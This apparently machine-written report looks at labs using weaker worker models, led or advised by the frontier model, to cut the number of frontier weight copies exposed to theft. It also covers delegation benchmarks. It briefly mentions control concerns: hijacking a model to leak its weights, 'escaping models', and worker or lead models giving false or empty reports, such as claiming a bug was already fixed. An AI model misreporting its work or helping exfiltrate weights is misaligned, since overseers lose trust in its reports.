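# Using weaker models as the research workforce to limit copies of the strongest AI model

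## What the arrangement is and why a laboratory might want it

Companies that build AI models now use those models for much of their own research. A company can use its strongest model for all of that work, or it can reserve that model for planning, advice and review and have weaker models do the investigating, coding and experimenting. Reserving the strongest model probably slows research somewhat, but it may improve security. A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. A company that uses its strongest model less can keep the weights loaded on fewer machines, and so has fewer machines to protect from a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal the weights.

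A company's frontier model is the strongest model it has, released or not. Worker models are the cheaper, weaker models that take over the delegated work.

### One task, done two ways

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model the same task: make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the task as a small-scale research loop in which the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again.

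A laboratory could have frontier-model agents do this entire task. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool (to open a file or start a program, for example), reads the result and decides on the next step. The model processes everything it reads or writes as tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Much of this text comes from long files and error logs. If the agents went through 10 million tokens before running out of improvements, the frontier model would have processed all 10 million.

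Now suppose that one frontier agent, the lead, reads a short description of the code, lists half a dozen changes worth trying and gives each one to a worker. The workers open the files, edit them, fix their own mistakes, run the timings and each send back a page of results. The lead reads the pages, drops the failures, combines what worked and assigns another round. The workers are weaker and need more attempts, so they use 14 million tokens in total, while the lead uses 600,000. The whole task uses more tokens than before, but the frontier model uses only 6% of the tokens it used when it did everything, a ratio called the frontier share. Alternatively, a worker can run the task and consult the frontier model as an advisor when it gets stuck.

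The workers might be last year's model or a smaller one from the same family. The company might also make them from the frontier model by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. A derived model of this kind carries some of the frontier model's ability, so someone who stole it would get some of that ability without stealing the frontier model itself.

Some evidence suggests that research divides along this line. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short at choosing goals. Judgment also improves from one model to the next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the human's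 choice. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, the best of April 2026, 64% of the time. Because the human had chosen badly at these moments, the percentages don't show how the models compare with researchers in general, but the rise suggests that a laboratory would want its newest model making the decisions.

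The same essay also reports a large improvement in execution. On the code-speed exercise, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A laboratory that gave this task to year-old models might lose most of that gain, unless good instructions from the lead can make up for what the workers lack.

### What a thief would get

The case for guarding weights in particular is that running a stolen model costs far less than developing one. The research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also need data and know-how, which those figures don't include. A thief who has the weights can skip all of this but needs chips to run the model, at a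 cost that RAND then put below half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply, and the developer cannot recover the stolen copy.

RAND sorts defenses into five security levels by the attackers each can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and a company's own disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which they can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures listed for the levels below it.

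RAND's advice on copies appears low on this scale, at SL2, where it says a company should centralize all copies of its weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. RAND treats this as critical because many other forms of security and control depend on it, though it is not itself a defense against a state. At SL4, the recommendations also include isolated storage for the weights and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. Such measures presumably hinder ordinary work, and a laboratory can tolerate them more easily on a few machines than on thousands. This is the most plausible way for fewer copies to improve security. Reducing the number of copies may do much less on its own, since RAND counts 38 ways of going after weights and a thief needs only one copy.

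### Four things that people call a copy

"Fewer copies" is ambiguous, and the different readings give very different counts.

| Term | What it is | Does it hold the weights? | What the arrangement does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | A file of the weights on disk, including backups and checkpoints (snapshots from training) | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Serving replica | One complete set of weights loaded on a group of chips, ready to answer requests | Yes | Reduces the number, if the frontier share falls far enough |
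| Site | A data center or other building that houses stored copies or replicas | Yes, through what it houses | Reduces the number only if the company also moves the remaining replicas together |
| Agent | A working loop with its own instructions and history | No | Reduces the number of frontier agents; worker agents may multiply |

One running copy of a model, or replica, can serve many agents. Chips can apply the same loaded weights to many requests in one pass, keeping only each agent's own text separate, and an agent makes no requests while it waits for an experiment to finish. If one replica can keep 200 agents going, a thousand agents need five replicas. Cutting the frontier share to 6%, as in the example, reduces that to 0.3 of a replica, which in practice means running one, probably with a spare. With 30,000 agents, the same assumptions reduce the number of replicas from 150 to nine.

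The figure of 200 is invented. The real figure depends on how many tokens per second the agents need and how many a replica can supply. Even so, the example shows that only a large research operation can remove many replicas, because a small one soon reaches the minimum of one. Cutting replicas also leaves any backups of the weights in place, so a laboratory that goes from 150 replicas to nine but keeps backups in four data centers still has four data centers to defend.

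### How much AI research already runs on AI

A laboratory could realistically run 30,000 agents at once. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Neither that article nor Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* breaks the total down by model, so it is unclear how many copies of a frontier model were involved.

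In the same disclosure, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, not that it directs other agents. Anthropic built the index itself, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. There is no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems may end up grading AI work, a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The June essay gives a simpler measure. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, though Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure only quantity. OpenAI increased the share of its computing power that goes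 into writing internal AI code a hundredfold over six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

At least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, leans away from this arrangement and seems to do a good deal of its research work with the strongest models available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) summarizes the company's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic described heavy internal use of Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

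How much this arrangement reduces the number of copies depends largely on whether the laboratory sells access to the frontier model. If it does, the copies serving customers may well outnumber those used for research, and they keep running however the laboratory organizes its research. If the model is used only internally, research accounts for most of the copies, so cutting its use there reduces the total almost proportionally.

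That second situation has become more likely. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use only, possibly for the systems' entire service life. They saw a competitive motive, since a company that automates its own researchers first pulls further ahead and gains by revealing less of what it has. By November 2026 the option was under open discussion for a different reason. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report a debate within both companies about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources described a worry that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

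An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The reply is correct at least about theft. Withholding a model from customers removes the replicas that would have served them, but the internal replicas remain, and their weights may be worth more to a foreign state because there is no legitimate way to use the model. Transformer raises the possibility that outsiders could gain access to internally deployed models, or that an insider could hijack a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. An "internal only" policy also might not stay strict. Mills mentions the idea of keeping frontier intelligence inside the top companies while offering outsiders products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. If those products ran on the frontier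 model, they would require some customer-facing replicas.

### From access rules to a division of labor

Existing security advice partly supports the arrangement. RAND recommends keeping the weights in fewer, better guarded places. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to highly advanced internal systems, based on necessity and potentially on security clearance. If a laboratory applies the test of necessity to AI agents as well as to employees, many of the agents in the code-speed task don't need the strongest model, because a cheaper one can open files and run timings. Extending this advice from access rules to a division of labor between models is an inference, but a small one.

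A laboratory might adopt the same design simply to save money, but the savings don't directly measure the reduction in copies of the frontier model's weights. In the earlier example, if a worker token costs a tenth as much as a frontier token, the bill falls by 80% while the frontier model's workload falls by 94%. The gap between these figures would change with other prices. If a cost study publishes only the bill, readers therefore have to work out the frontier workload, which is more relevant to security, and then estimate the number of replicas from it.

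Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on two quantities. The first is how much research speed the laboratory loses, measured as progress per unit of calendar time relative to a laboratory that uses the frontier model for everything. According to Globaia, a third-party dashboard, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and judged that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised METR. With substantial uncertainty, METR credited AI with roughly 80% of the speedup. On those figures, a laboratory whose AI help fell back to the level of that earlier period would slow from 2 times the earlier pace to about 1.2 times, a loss of some 40%. Using workers only slightly weaker than the frontier model should reduce research speed much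 less, particularly with the frontier model still directing them.

The other quantity is the number of frontier copies removed, meaning serving replicas, since the number of stored copies barely changes. The two quantities trade off, because each decision or review the laboratory hands back to the frontier model may recover some speed but adds to the load on the remaining replicas.

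## Having the strong model lead and hand out subtasks

The most direct way to divide the work is to have the frontier model lead every task and delegate the parts that need less skill. Researchers have tried this on repairing software, building programs from scratch and searching large document collections. In the best results, spending on the frontier model fell by two thirds or more, but in others it did not fall. The savings seem to depend largely on how long the tasks are and which parts the frontier model does itself.

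### One task, step by step

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes a harness for this division of labor. A harness is the software that sends a model each request, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. This one builds on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can already start helper agents with separate histories. A relay between Claude Code and the models sends the main loop's requests to the frontier model and the helpers' requests to a small model on other chips. Gu and Lin trained neither model, so a laboratory could replace either one.

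One of the test tasks was to add module-loading options to the interpreter for ABS, a programming language. The lead, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, started by sending a worker a brief of about 40 words. The lead asked the worker to find the code that loads modules, identify the functions to change and the commands that run the tests, edit nothing, and report back in at most 150 words with file paths and line numbers.

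A worker starts with the brief but none of the lead's earlier conversation. It searches, opens files and runs programs in its own loop, on the same copy of the code. On a typical task in this set, the workers together ran about 24 searches, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. That output stays in the workers' histories, and only their final reports reach the lead. The lead reads a report, opens the few passages its fix will depend on and edits the code itself. It can then send a worker to run the tests and report only the failures.

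Gu and Lin give the lead model a short written instruction to delegate investigation and checking but make the code changes itself. In the same instruction, they ask it to start independent subtasks in parallel, keep no separate task list, and check any reported fact before relying on it.

### Why the lead has much less to read

A model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so at every step the harness resends the whole history of the task, including every file the model has opened and every error message. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of text and each step adds 1,000. At the hundredth step the model reads 109,000 tokens, and over all 100 steps it reads 5.95 million. If workers take over enough of the task that the lead needs only 25 steps, the lead reads 0.55 million tokens, or 9% as many. In general, *n* steps require reading *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, where *s* is the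 starting text and *a* is the amount each step adds, so on a long task the total grows with roughly the square of the number of steps.

The workers re-read their own histories too, but those start out nearly empty and stay short. Breaking one long loop into several short ones therefore reduces the total amount of re-reading, even if the same model runs all of them.

Cost falls less steeply than the token count because providers store the processed form of text that a model has already read and charge less to reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Gu and Lin paid $2 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6.1-Sol, 10 cents for cached input and $10 for output. They report shares of cost at these prices rather than shares of tokens or numbers of replicas, though all three should move in the same direction.

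Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, compared the work of planning and execution in teams where one model writes a plan and another carries it out. The executor read roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, most of them tool output, and cost a median of six times as much per task as the planner. If that cost ratio also held for two equally priced models, the planner would account for about a seventh of the total cost.

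### How far frontier use falls

Gu and Lin used Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 as the main worker, a model with 27 billion weights that runs on a single workstation chip. They compared GPT-6.1-Sol leading such workers with GPT-6.1-Sol doing all the work, where any helpers it started also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol. DeepSWE, the hardest of their three coding sets, consists of long software engineering tasks graded by hidden tests.

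| Task set | Solved by the frontier model alone | Solved with the 27B worker | Frontier calls per task | Frontier cost, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 46 | 46 | 32 → 13 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | 63 | 63 | 61 → 20 | 37% |
| DeepSWE (50 tasks) | 29 | 29 | 176 → 47 | 33% |
| Search questions (694) | 663 | 663 | 8 → 4 | 41% |

The saving grows with the length of the task. On coding tasks that took the frontier model fewer than 25 calls by itself, delegation cut its cost only to about 60% of the original, and it raised the cost on 11% of them. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter of the original. This is encouraging for a research laboratory, where many tasks are long.

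On the search questions, the saving depended on how much text the lead would have read without workers. In one test, the documents were files and a command could pull out just the matching lines, so frontier cost fell only to 63%. In the others, the search engine returned whole documents and workers did most of the reading, so frontier cost fell to between 25% and 31%.

The saving also depends on how the lead model works. When Gu and Lin replaced GPT-6.1-Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 on the DeepSWE tasks, frontier cost fell only to 69%. GPT-6.1-Sol edits, tests and fixes in a long loop that takes 84 turns per task when it works alone, and it could hand much of this to workers. Opus 5.5 plans first and needs only 18 turns alone, so it had less to hand off and still took 13 turns with workers. It used them mostly to learn about the code before its first edit, and its briefs averaged 130 words, against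 45 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Opus 5.5 solved 34 tasks alone and an average of 38 with workers. A laboratory whose frontier model already needs so few turns should probably plan for the smaller saving.

Delegation slowed the work. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and the short tasks in SWE-bench Verified took about twice as long. Gu and Lin attribute the delay mainly to the worker's hardware, which they shared with other users, so faster chips or more of them might shorten it. Longer tasks may not slow a whole research program to the same degree, since many can run in parallel.

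### How much of the saving needs a weaker model

Even when GPT-6.1-Sol is the only model used, it delegates to other copies of itself. It did so on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and these helpers accounted for 53% of its cost. Gu and Lin could therefore vary the helper model and the written instruction separately. They also tried a much smaller worker, MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Each cell below gives the frontier cost, relative to GPT-6.1-Sol working as usual, and the number of tasks solved out of 50.

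| Model that runs the helpers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100%, 29 solved | 60%, 34 solved |
| Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 | 55%, 28 solved | 33%, 29 solved |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 51%, 22 solved | 34%, 30 solved |

Without a weaker model, the instruction alone cut the cost to 60% and reduced the lead's turns from 84 per task to 52. Gu and Lin break down how the lead's behavior changed only for the runs with small workers. In those runs, the lead dropped nearly all of the 23 calls per task it had used to keep a task list and message its helpers, and it ran the tests once or twice instead of about eight times. Similar changes probably explain part of the saving without a weaker model. A laboratory could adopt the instruction immediately and keep using its frontier model for everything.

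That changes the baseline for judging the arrangement. Instructed leads with 27B workers cut frontier cost by 67% compared with GPT-6.1-Sol working in its usual way. Compared with GPT-6.1-Sol given the same instruction, they cut it from 60% to 33% of its usual level, a reduction of 45%. The second comparison isolates what a laboratory gains by bringing in weaker models, and it is fairer if the laboratory would have improved its agents' habits anyway.

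The instruction also kept the results from dropping when the worker was very weak. Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, the 27B model solved five and the 2B model solved none. On 50 tasks, a lead with 2B workers solved 22 without the instruction and 30 with it, while GPT-6.1-Sol alone solved 29. When the lead hands out narrow questions and writes the code itself, a weaker worker mostly just takes more steps, though how strong the workers should be depends on what else the laboratory wants from them.

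### How firm the finding of no loss is

A tie at 29 tasks out of 50 is weak evidence that delegation doesn't reduce performance. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 19 percentage points either way, so a real loss of ten points could easily go undetected. Both systems attempted the same tasks, which narrows the margin by an amount that depends on how often they solved the same ones. In a similar comparison in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026), the two systems had different outcomes on only five tasks out of 50. The same level of agreement here would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

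The three coding sets combined also give a tie, at 138 of 175 tasks, with an unpaired margin of error of about 9 points. The tie on the search questions is firmer, because 694 questions reduce the margin to about 2 points. But those questions were easy for GPT-6.1-Sol, which missed only 31 when working alone, so the tie is weak evidence about work near the limit of what a frontier model can do, where much AI research lies.

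The weaker workers compare less well with the instructed frontier model. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 34 of the 50 DeepSWE tasks under the instruction with its own copies as helpers, and 29 or 30 with weaker helpers. A gap of four or five tasks is well within the noise, but if it is real, a laboratory that switches to weaker workers gives up some of the performance of a well-run frontier team.

Gu and Lin also chose their coding tasks from those that every system had finished without an infrastructure failure, so any tendency of the more complicated system to break down would not show up in the results.

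### When cheap workers write the code

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested which stage of a job a lead should delegate. Its main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each task, agents receive a finished program and its documentation, and must write new code that behaves identically to the program. They may run the program but not take it apart. Hidden tests score the new code, and a perfect score is 1.

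Samway and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family that costs roughly a twentieth as much per token, for the workers. They had the lead use workers only to explore the program before any coding, only to write code, only to test the finished code, or for all three. The figures below come from teams whose lead could keep working while the workers ran, and the costs are for the whole team.

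| Team | Mean score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Sol, with Luna workers exploring | 0.605 | $0.50 | 3.3 |
| Sol, with Luna workers writing code | 0.563 | $0.45 | 3.5 |
| Sol, with Luna workers testing | 0.581 | $0.48 | 4.4 |
| Sol, with Luna workers at all three stages | 0.581 | $0.72 | 4.5 |
| Sol, with Sol workers exploring | 0.636 | $1.24 | 5.1 |
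| Sol, with Sol workers writing code | 0.593 | $0.84 | 4.2 |

Workers running Luna, the weaker model, raised the team's score when they explored and lowered it when they wrote code. As explorers, they added 47.5% of what Sol workers would have added, for 13.9% of the extra cost. The drop from using them as coders was only 1.4 points, but it is probably not noise, because repeated runs of the same set-up differed by about a point at most, and a team whose lead waited for its Luna coders scored almost the same. Sol workers who wrote code raised the score, so the drop comes from Luna's code as well as from splitting up the coding.

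Larger teams widened this gap. With 16 Luna workers exploring, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, though Samway and colleagues ran each of these fixed-size teams only once. The all-Sol team in that comparison appears to be the one that delegated every stage, which cost $2.55 per task. If so, the 17 agents would have cost about 77 cents, twice as much as Sol alone. Each explorer ran the mystery program about seven times regardless of team size, so a bigger team gathered more information. Extra coders only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. As their number rose from two to 16, the average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, and Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% to 85%. The lead still ran the original program only five or six times in its final check.

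The cheaper workers helped produce a better program, but none of these results shows a fall in frontier use. Samway and colleagues report the team's total cost and the workers' share of the tokens (35% to 45% when Luna explored), but the lead's own use can be estimated from a team made up entirely of Luna. That team used about the same number of explorers and cost 4 cents per task, including the lead. If Luna explorers cost no more than that under a Sol lead, Sol accounted for at least 46 of the 50 cents in the table, compared with 38 cents when it worked alone. In teams whose lead waited for its workers, the total was 40 cents, so Sol's own use stayed roughly level.

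Two differences from Gu and Lin's tests probably explain this. The ProgramBench tasks were short, with Sol making only about 22 tool calls on each when it worked alone, and Gu and Lin found their smallest savings on short tasks. Gu and Lin also told their lead to take as few steps as possible, but Samway and colleagues told theirs to explore other parts of the program while its explorers were running. A laboratory that wants to run fewer frontier copies has to tell the lead explicitly to do less itself and measure whether it does, since a lead with helpers may otherwise use them to get more done.

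### Which subtasks a laboratory can delegate

The two studies divide the labor in similar ways. Samway and colleagues call the exploring workers "planners", but these workers run the program, record how it behaves and report to the lead, which makes the plan. Their work closely resembles the investigation that Gu and Lin delegate. In both studies, cheap models gathered information well enough for the strong model to use it, and the results were best when the strong model wrote the difficult code.

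Liu seems to contradict this. In his experiment, a cheap worker, GPT-5-mini, wrote all of the code, and a stronger manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could not open the files. The manager read the bug report, asked for information, wrote a plan and commented on the result. The pair fixed 62% of 200 bugs, against 60% for the strong model alone and 51% for the weak one alone. The 2-point difference between the pair and the strong model has an unpaired margin of error of about 10 points, but the plan apparently made up for much of the worker's weakness. Liu estimated from typical prompts and sessions, rather than measuring, that the manager used about 6,600 tokens per bug, 22% of the 30,000 the strong model used alone.

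What the worker had to write mostly explains the contradiction. Liu's manager specified the exact changes, ideally as passages to find and the text to replace them with. The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported faults in existing Python projects, where a fix usually touches little code. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result on the same benchmark. A team with GPT-5.4 planning and the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 carrying out the plan scored 44 points higher than dividing the tasks between GPT-5.4-only and MiniMax-only teams would have scored at the same cost.

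Samway and colleagues found an exception of the same kind when they ran their teams on Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from a skeleton that already contains the file layout, empty functions and tests. Writing code was the most useful stage to delegate in eight of ten settings. This result is only suggestive, because they tested only 16 libraries and Sol rebuilt 12 of them perfectly. But it makes sense, since the skeleton supplies the plan and leaves many independent functions to fill in.

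These results suggest that workers can write code when the design is already settled and a test can show whether the code is right. This is narrower than the routine coding a laboratory would naturally want to give them, as in the code-speed example, where workers edited the files themselves. It includes exact edits, functions with fixed inputs and outputs, and throwaway scripts that reproduce a bug or time a run, of which Gu and Lin's workers wrote about four per task. Code that looks ordinary falls outside it if questions about structure are still undecided, as they are when rebuilding a program from its behavior. The lead can make such work suitable for workers by specifying it precisely, but that also uses frontier tokens.

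Whether the planner or the executor matters more also varies by field. Jiang and colleagues upgraded each role separately, from a weaker model to a stronger one, and measured how much each upgrade helped. With small open-weight models, a better planner added 29 points on a test of retrieving medical records, and a better executor added only 3. On questions about financial documents, a better executor added 34 points, while a better planner subtracted 6. In coding, only the planner mattered with small models, but with stronger commercial models a better planner added 25 points and a better executor 23. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a strong lead makes up for weak workers on every kind of task. It would have to test its own task types, and upgrading one role at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did, is a simple way to do that.

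None of these experiments involved research on AI models. In such research, the tasks most like the delegated subtasks are probably searching old experiment logs, reproducing a failed training run and measuring the speed of a program. Designing an experiment whose result might be ambiguous seems more like the work the lead model kept.

Stronger frontier models may also gain less from having a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. This would matter less to a laboratory that wants fewer frontier copies than to a company that uses teams to get better results, because the laboratory only needs the team to match the frontier model.

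### Errors in the workers' reports

The lead sees a summary of what happened, so it inherits any errors in the summary. Gu and Lin guard against this by asking for file paths, line numbers and exact error messages, which the lead can look up in one step. In their search tests, the harness also marks whether each passage a worker quotes appears word for word in the cited document. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the worker's conclusion.

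Gu and Lin do not report how often the workers were wrong. The indirect evidence is fairly reassuring, since a 2B worker that could solve no task alone did no visible harm under a well-instructed lead. But the lead's own test runs fell from about eight per task to one or two, so it was relying on the workers' reports for many test results. The instruction contains both the warning about errors and the rule that the lead writes the code, so we can't tell from the poor results without it which of the two did more to protect the lead.

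Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. In one of Liu's tasks, a correct fix needed an extra parameter that no exploration report had mentioned, so the manager's plan left it out. The team solved the task only when the worker noticed, while writing the code, that the parameter was needed. In another run with the same settings, the worker missed it. Giving workers some freedom helps. The team fixed 52% of 50 bugs when Liu ordered workers to follow the plan exactly, 54% when he always let them use their judgment, and 64% when they had freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections afterward. This ranking is tentative, because Liu cautions that identical runs can give different results and that his 50-bug comparisons indicate the direction of a difference but not its precise size.

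Weak workers can also report plans instead of findings. When Liu's manager gave GPT-5-mini a broad assignment, the model often returned a description of what it intended to do, without having investigated anything. It was reliable only when given a single specific request. This favors assigning many narrow tasks instead of a few broad ones, but the number has to be limited. In an early run, the manager created 317 exploration tasks for one bug and crashed the system, so Liu capped them at three per round.

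Some failures come from the lead. When Liu let the manager open files, it tended to glance at the code and report that the bug was already fixed, and it solved at most one of five trial tasks. Gu and Lin's newer leads had full access and did not have this problem, so it may have been a weakness of the earlier model. In the teams that Samway and colleagues studied, leads that could keep working while their workers ran sometimes acted on partial results or finished before the workers did. With only brief instructions, all-Sol teams with such leads scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. Instructing the lead to collect every report first closed the gap. Letting agents message one another during the work did not help, and Luna workers got the format or the address wrong in about half of their messages.

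A weak lead wastes its workers' effort. When Liu used GPT-5-mini as both manager and worker, the pair fixed 42% of 50 bugs, compared with 44% for GPT-5-mini alone, because the manager misread reports and the worker carried out bad plans. This is the best argument for using the scarce frontier model to lead.

In AI research, the lead can drop a good idea because a worker tested it badly, a problem that these software benchmarks mostly lack. If a worker makes a mistake in the code and reports that the idea failed, the lead will probably abandon it, and no hidden test will show that the idea was good. The lead can catch this by asking for evidence that the experiment worked, such as a demonstration that the same code reproduces a known improvement, or by having a second worker repeat failed experiments on the more promising ideas. The workers do most of this checking, so it takes time and worker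 tokens but adds little to the frontier model's load.

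## Having weaker models do the work and the strong model advise, review or select

When the frontier model leads a task, it is needed from start to finish. A laboratory can instead put a worker in charge and use the frontier model only when the worker asks for advice, hands in finished work, or fails and passes the whole task on. For some problems, the laboratory can also have workers make hundreds of attempts and use the frontier model only on the promising ones. These designs can use the frontier model much less than having it lead, but in most tests so far the team has done worse than the frontier model alone.

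### Advice while the worker runs the task

Anthropic sells advice as a ready-made feature, described in its *Advisor tool* documentation. The worker can call the advisor as it would any other tool, such as file editing or web search. It decides when to call but doesn't write a question. Instead, Anthropic's servers send the advisor the worker's entire transcript, including its instructions and every tool result. The advisor has no tools of its own. It returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens of text, or 1,400 to 1,800 tokens counting the reasoning it generates first. The worker receives only the text and continues the task.

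Anthropic's launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), compares workers that have an advisor with the same workers alone. With Opus 4.6 as advisor, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 solved 2.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 coding problems in nine programming languages, at 11.9% lower cost per task. Some of that saving may have come from turning off Sonnet's extended reasoning, which Anthropic did only in the advised runs. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 41.2% with an advisor and 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

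A laboratory that wants to replace its frontier model needs to know how close an advised worker comes to the frontier model alone. These figures don't measure that, but a later result does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that on SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 advised by the stronger Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost. Sonnet 5 called the advisor about once per task. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the same result less precisely, as within 10% of Fable 5's score.

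The frontier share in that test was probably far below 63%. At the August 2026 prices listed in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), a Sonnet 5 token cost a fifth as much as a Fable 5 token. If Sonnet 5 had used only as many tokens as Fable 5 uses alone, it would have cost 20% as much, leaving 43% of Fable 5's solo cost for a single consultation. More likely, Sonnet 5 took more steps than Fable 5 would have and accounted for most of the cost.

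### What the advisor has to read

Counting only the tokens an advisor writes can greatly understate the cost of its advice. At Lehrburger's prices for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, reading a 100,000-token transcript costs $1 and writing 1,600 tokens of advice costs 8 cents.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much the frontier model would have read by itself. In the earlier example, a task starts with 10,000 tokens of text and adds 1,000 at each of 100 steps, so a frontier model working alone reads 5.95 million tokens. If a worker does the task and consults the frontier model only at steps 10, 50 and 100, the frontier model reads 19,000, 59,000 and 109,000 tokens, for a total of 187,000, or about 3% as much.

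Prompt caching makes the comparison much less favorable, because nearly all of the frontier model's own reading is re-reading, which costs a tenth of the usual price. If each cached token counts as a tenth of a token, the frontier model's own reading falls to 693,000 tokens, and the three consultations amount to 27% of that. Caching the advisor's transcript between calls would lower this share to about 17%. Anthropic leaves that option off by default and recommends it only for tasks with three or more calls. The cache also lasts an hour at most, so if a worker waits overnight for a training run, the advisor has to read everything again.

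Prices are only a rough guide to chip use, and reading and writing load a replica differently, which matters when estimating the number of replicas. A laboratory that builds its own advisor could send it a summary instead of the full transcript, but the advisor would inherit any errors in the summary, as a lead model does.

### How much advice recovers

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test of advice, because they also measured the strong model alone and varied the timing of the consultations. The worker was Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting, and it could consult the advisor, Gemini 3.1 Pro on a high setting, at most four times per task. The tasks were bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, various command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and customer-service conversations for a telecom company from τ²-bench.

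| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 18% solved | 21% | 73% |
| Advice at random moments | 28% | 31% | 86% |
| Advice by a fixed rule | 41% | 35% | 83% |
| Advice by a learned controller | 48% | 35% | 93% |
| Strong model alone | 62% | 51% | 98% |
| Total cost with the controller, relative to the strong model alone | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| Estimated strong-model cost with the controller, on the same scale | 15% | 14% | 13% |

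The last row multiplies the number of consultations per task by the average cost of one, which Sowietzki and colleagues measured while setting up the controller. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, 2.78 consultations at 4.9 cents each cost about 14 cents per task, while the strong model alone cost 92 cents. The strong model therefore did about a seventh of the work it does alone. It recovered between 44% and 81% of the difference between the two models.

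That is less frontier use than Gu and Lin measured for a lead model, which kept 33% to 44% of the frontier cost. But the advised worker lost 5 to 17 points, while their lead showed no visible loss. More advice narrows the loss. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten consultations and had the worker consult at every opportunity, it solved 55% of the SWE-bench tasks. It consulted nearly twice as often as it did under the controller, which would put the strong model's cost at somewhat under 30% of its former level.

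These losses are probably larger than a laboratory would see with last year's best model as the worker. Gemini 3 Flash solved less than a third as many SWE-bench tasks as its advisor, and last year's best model would probably be closer in ability to the frontier model.

### Deciding when to ask

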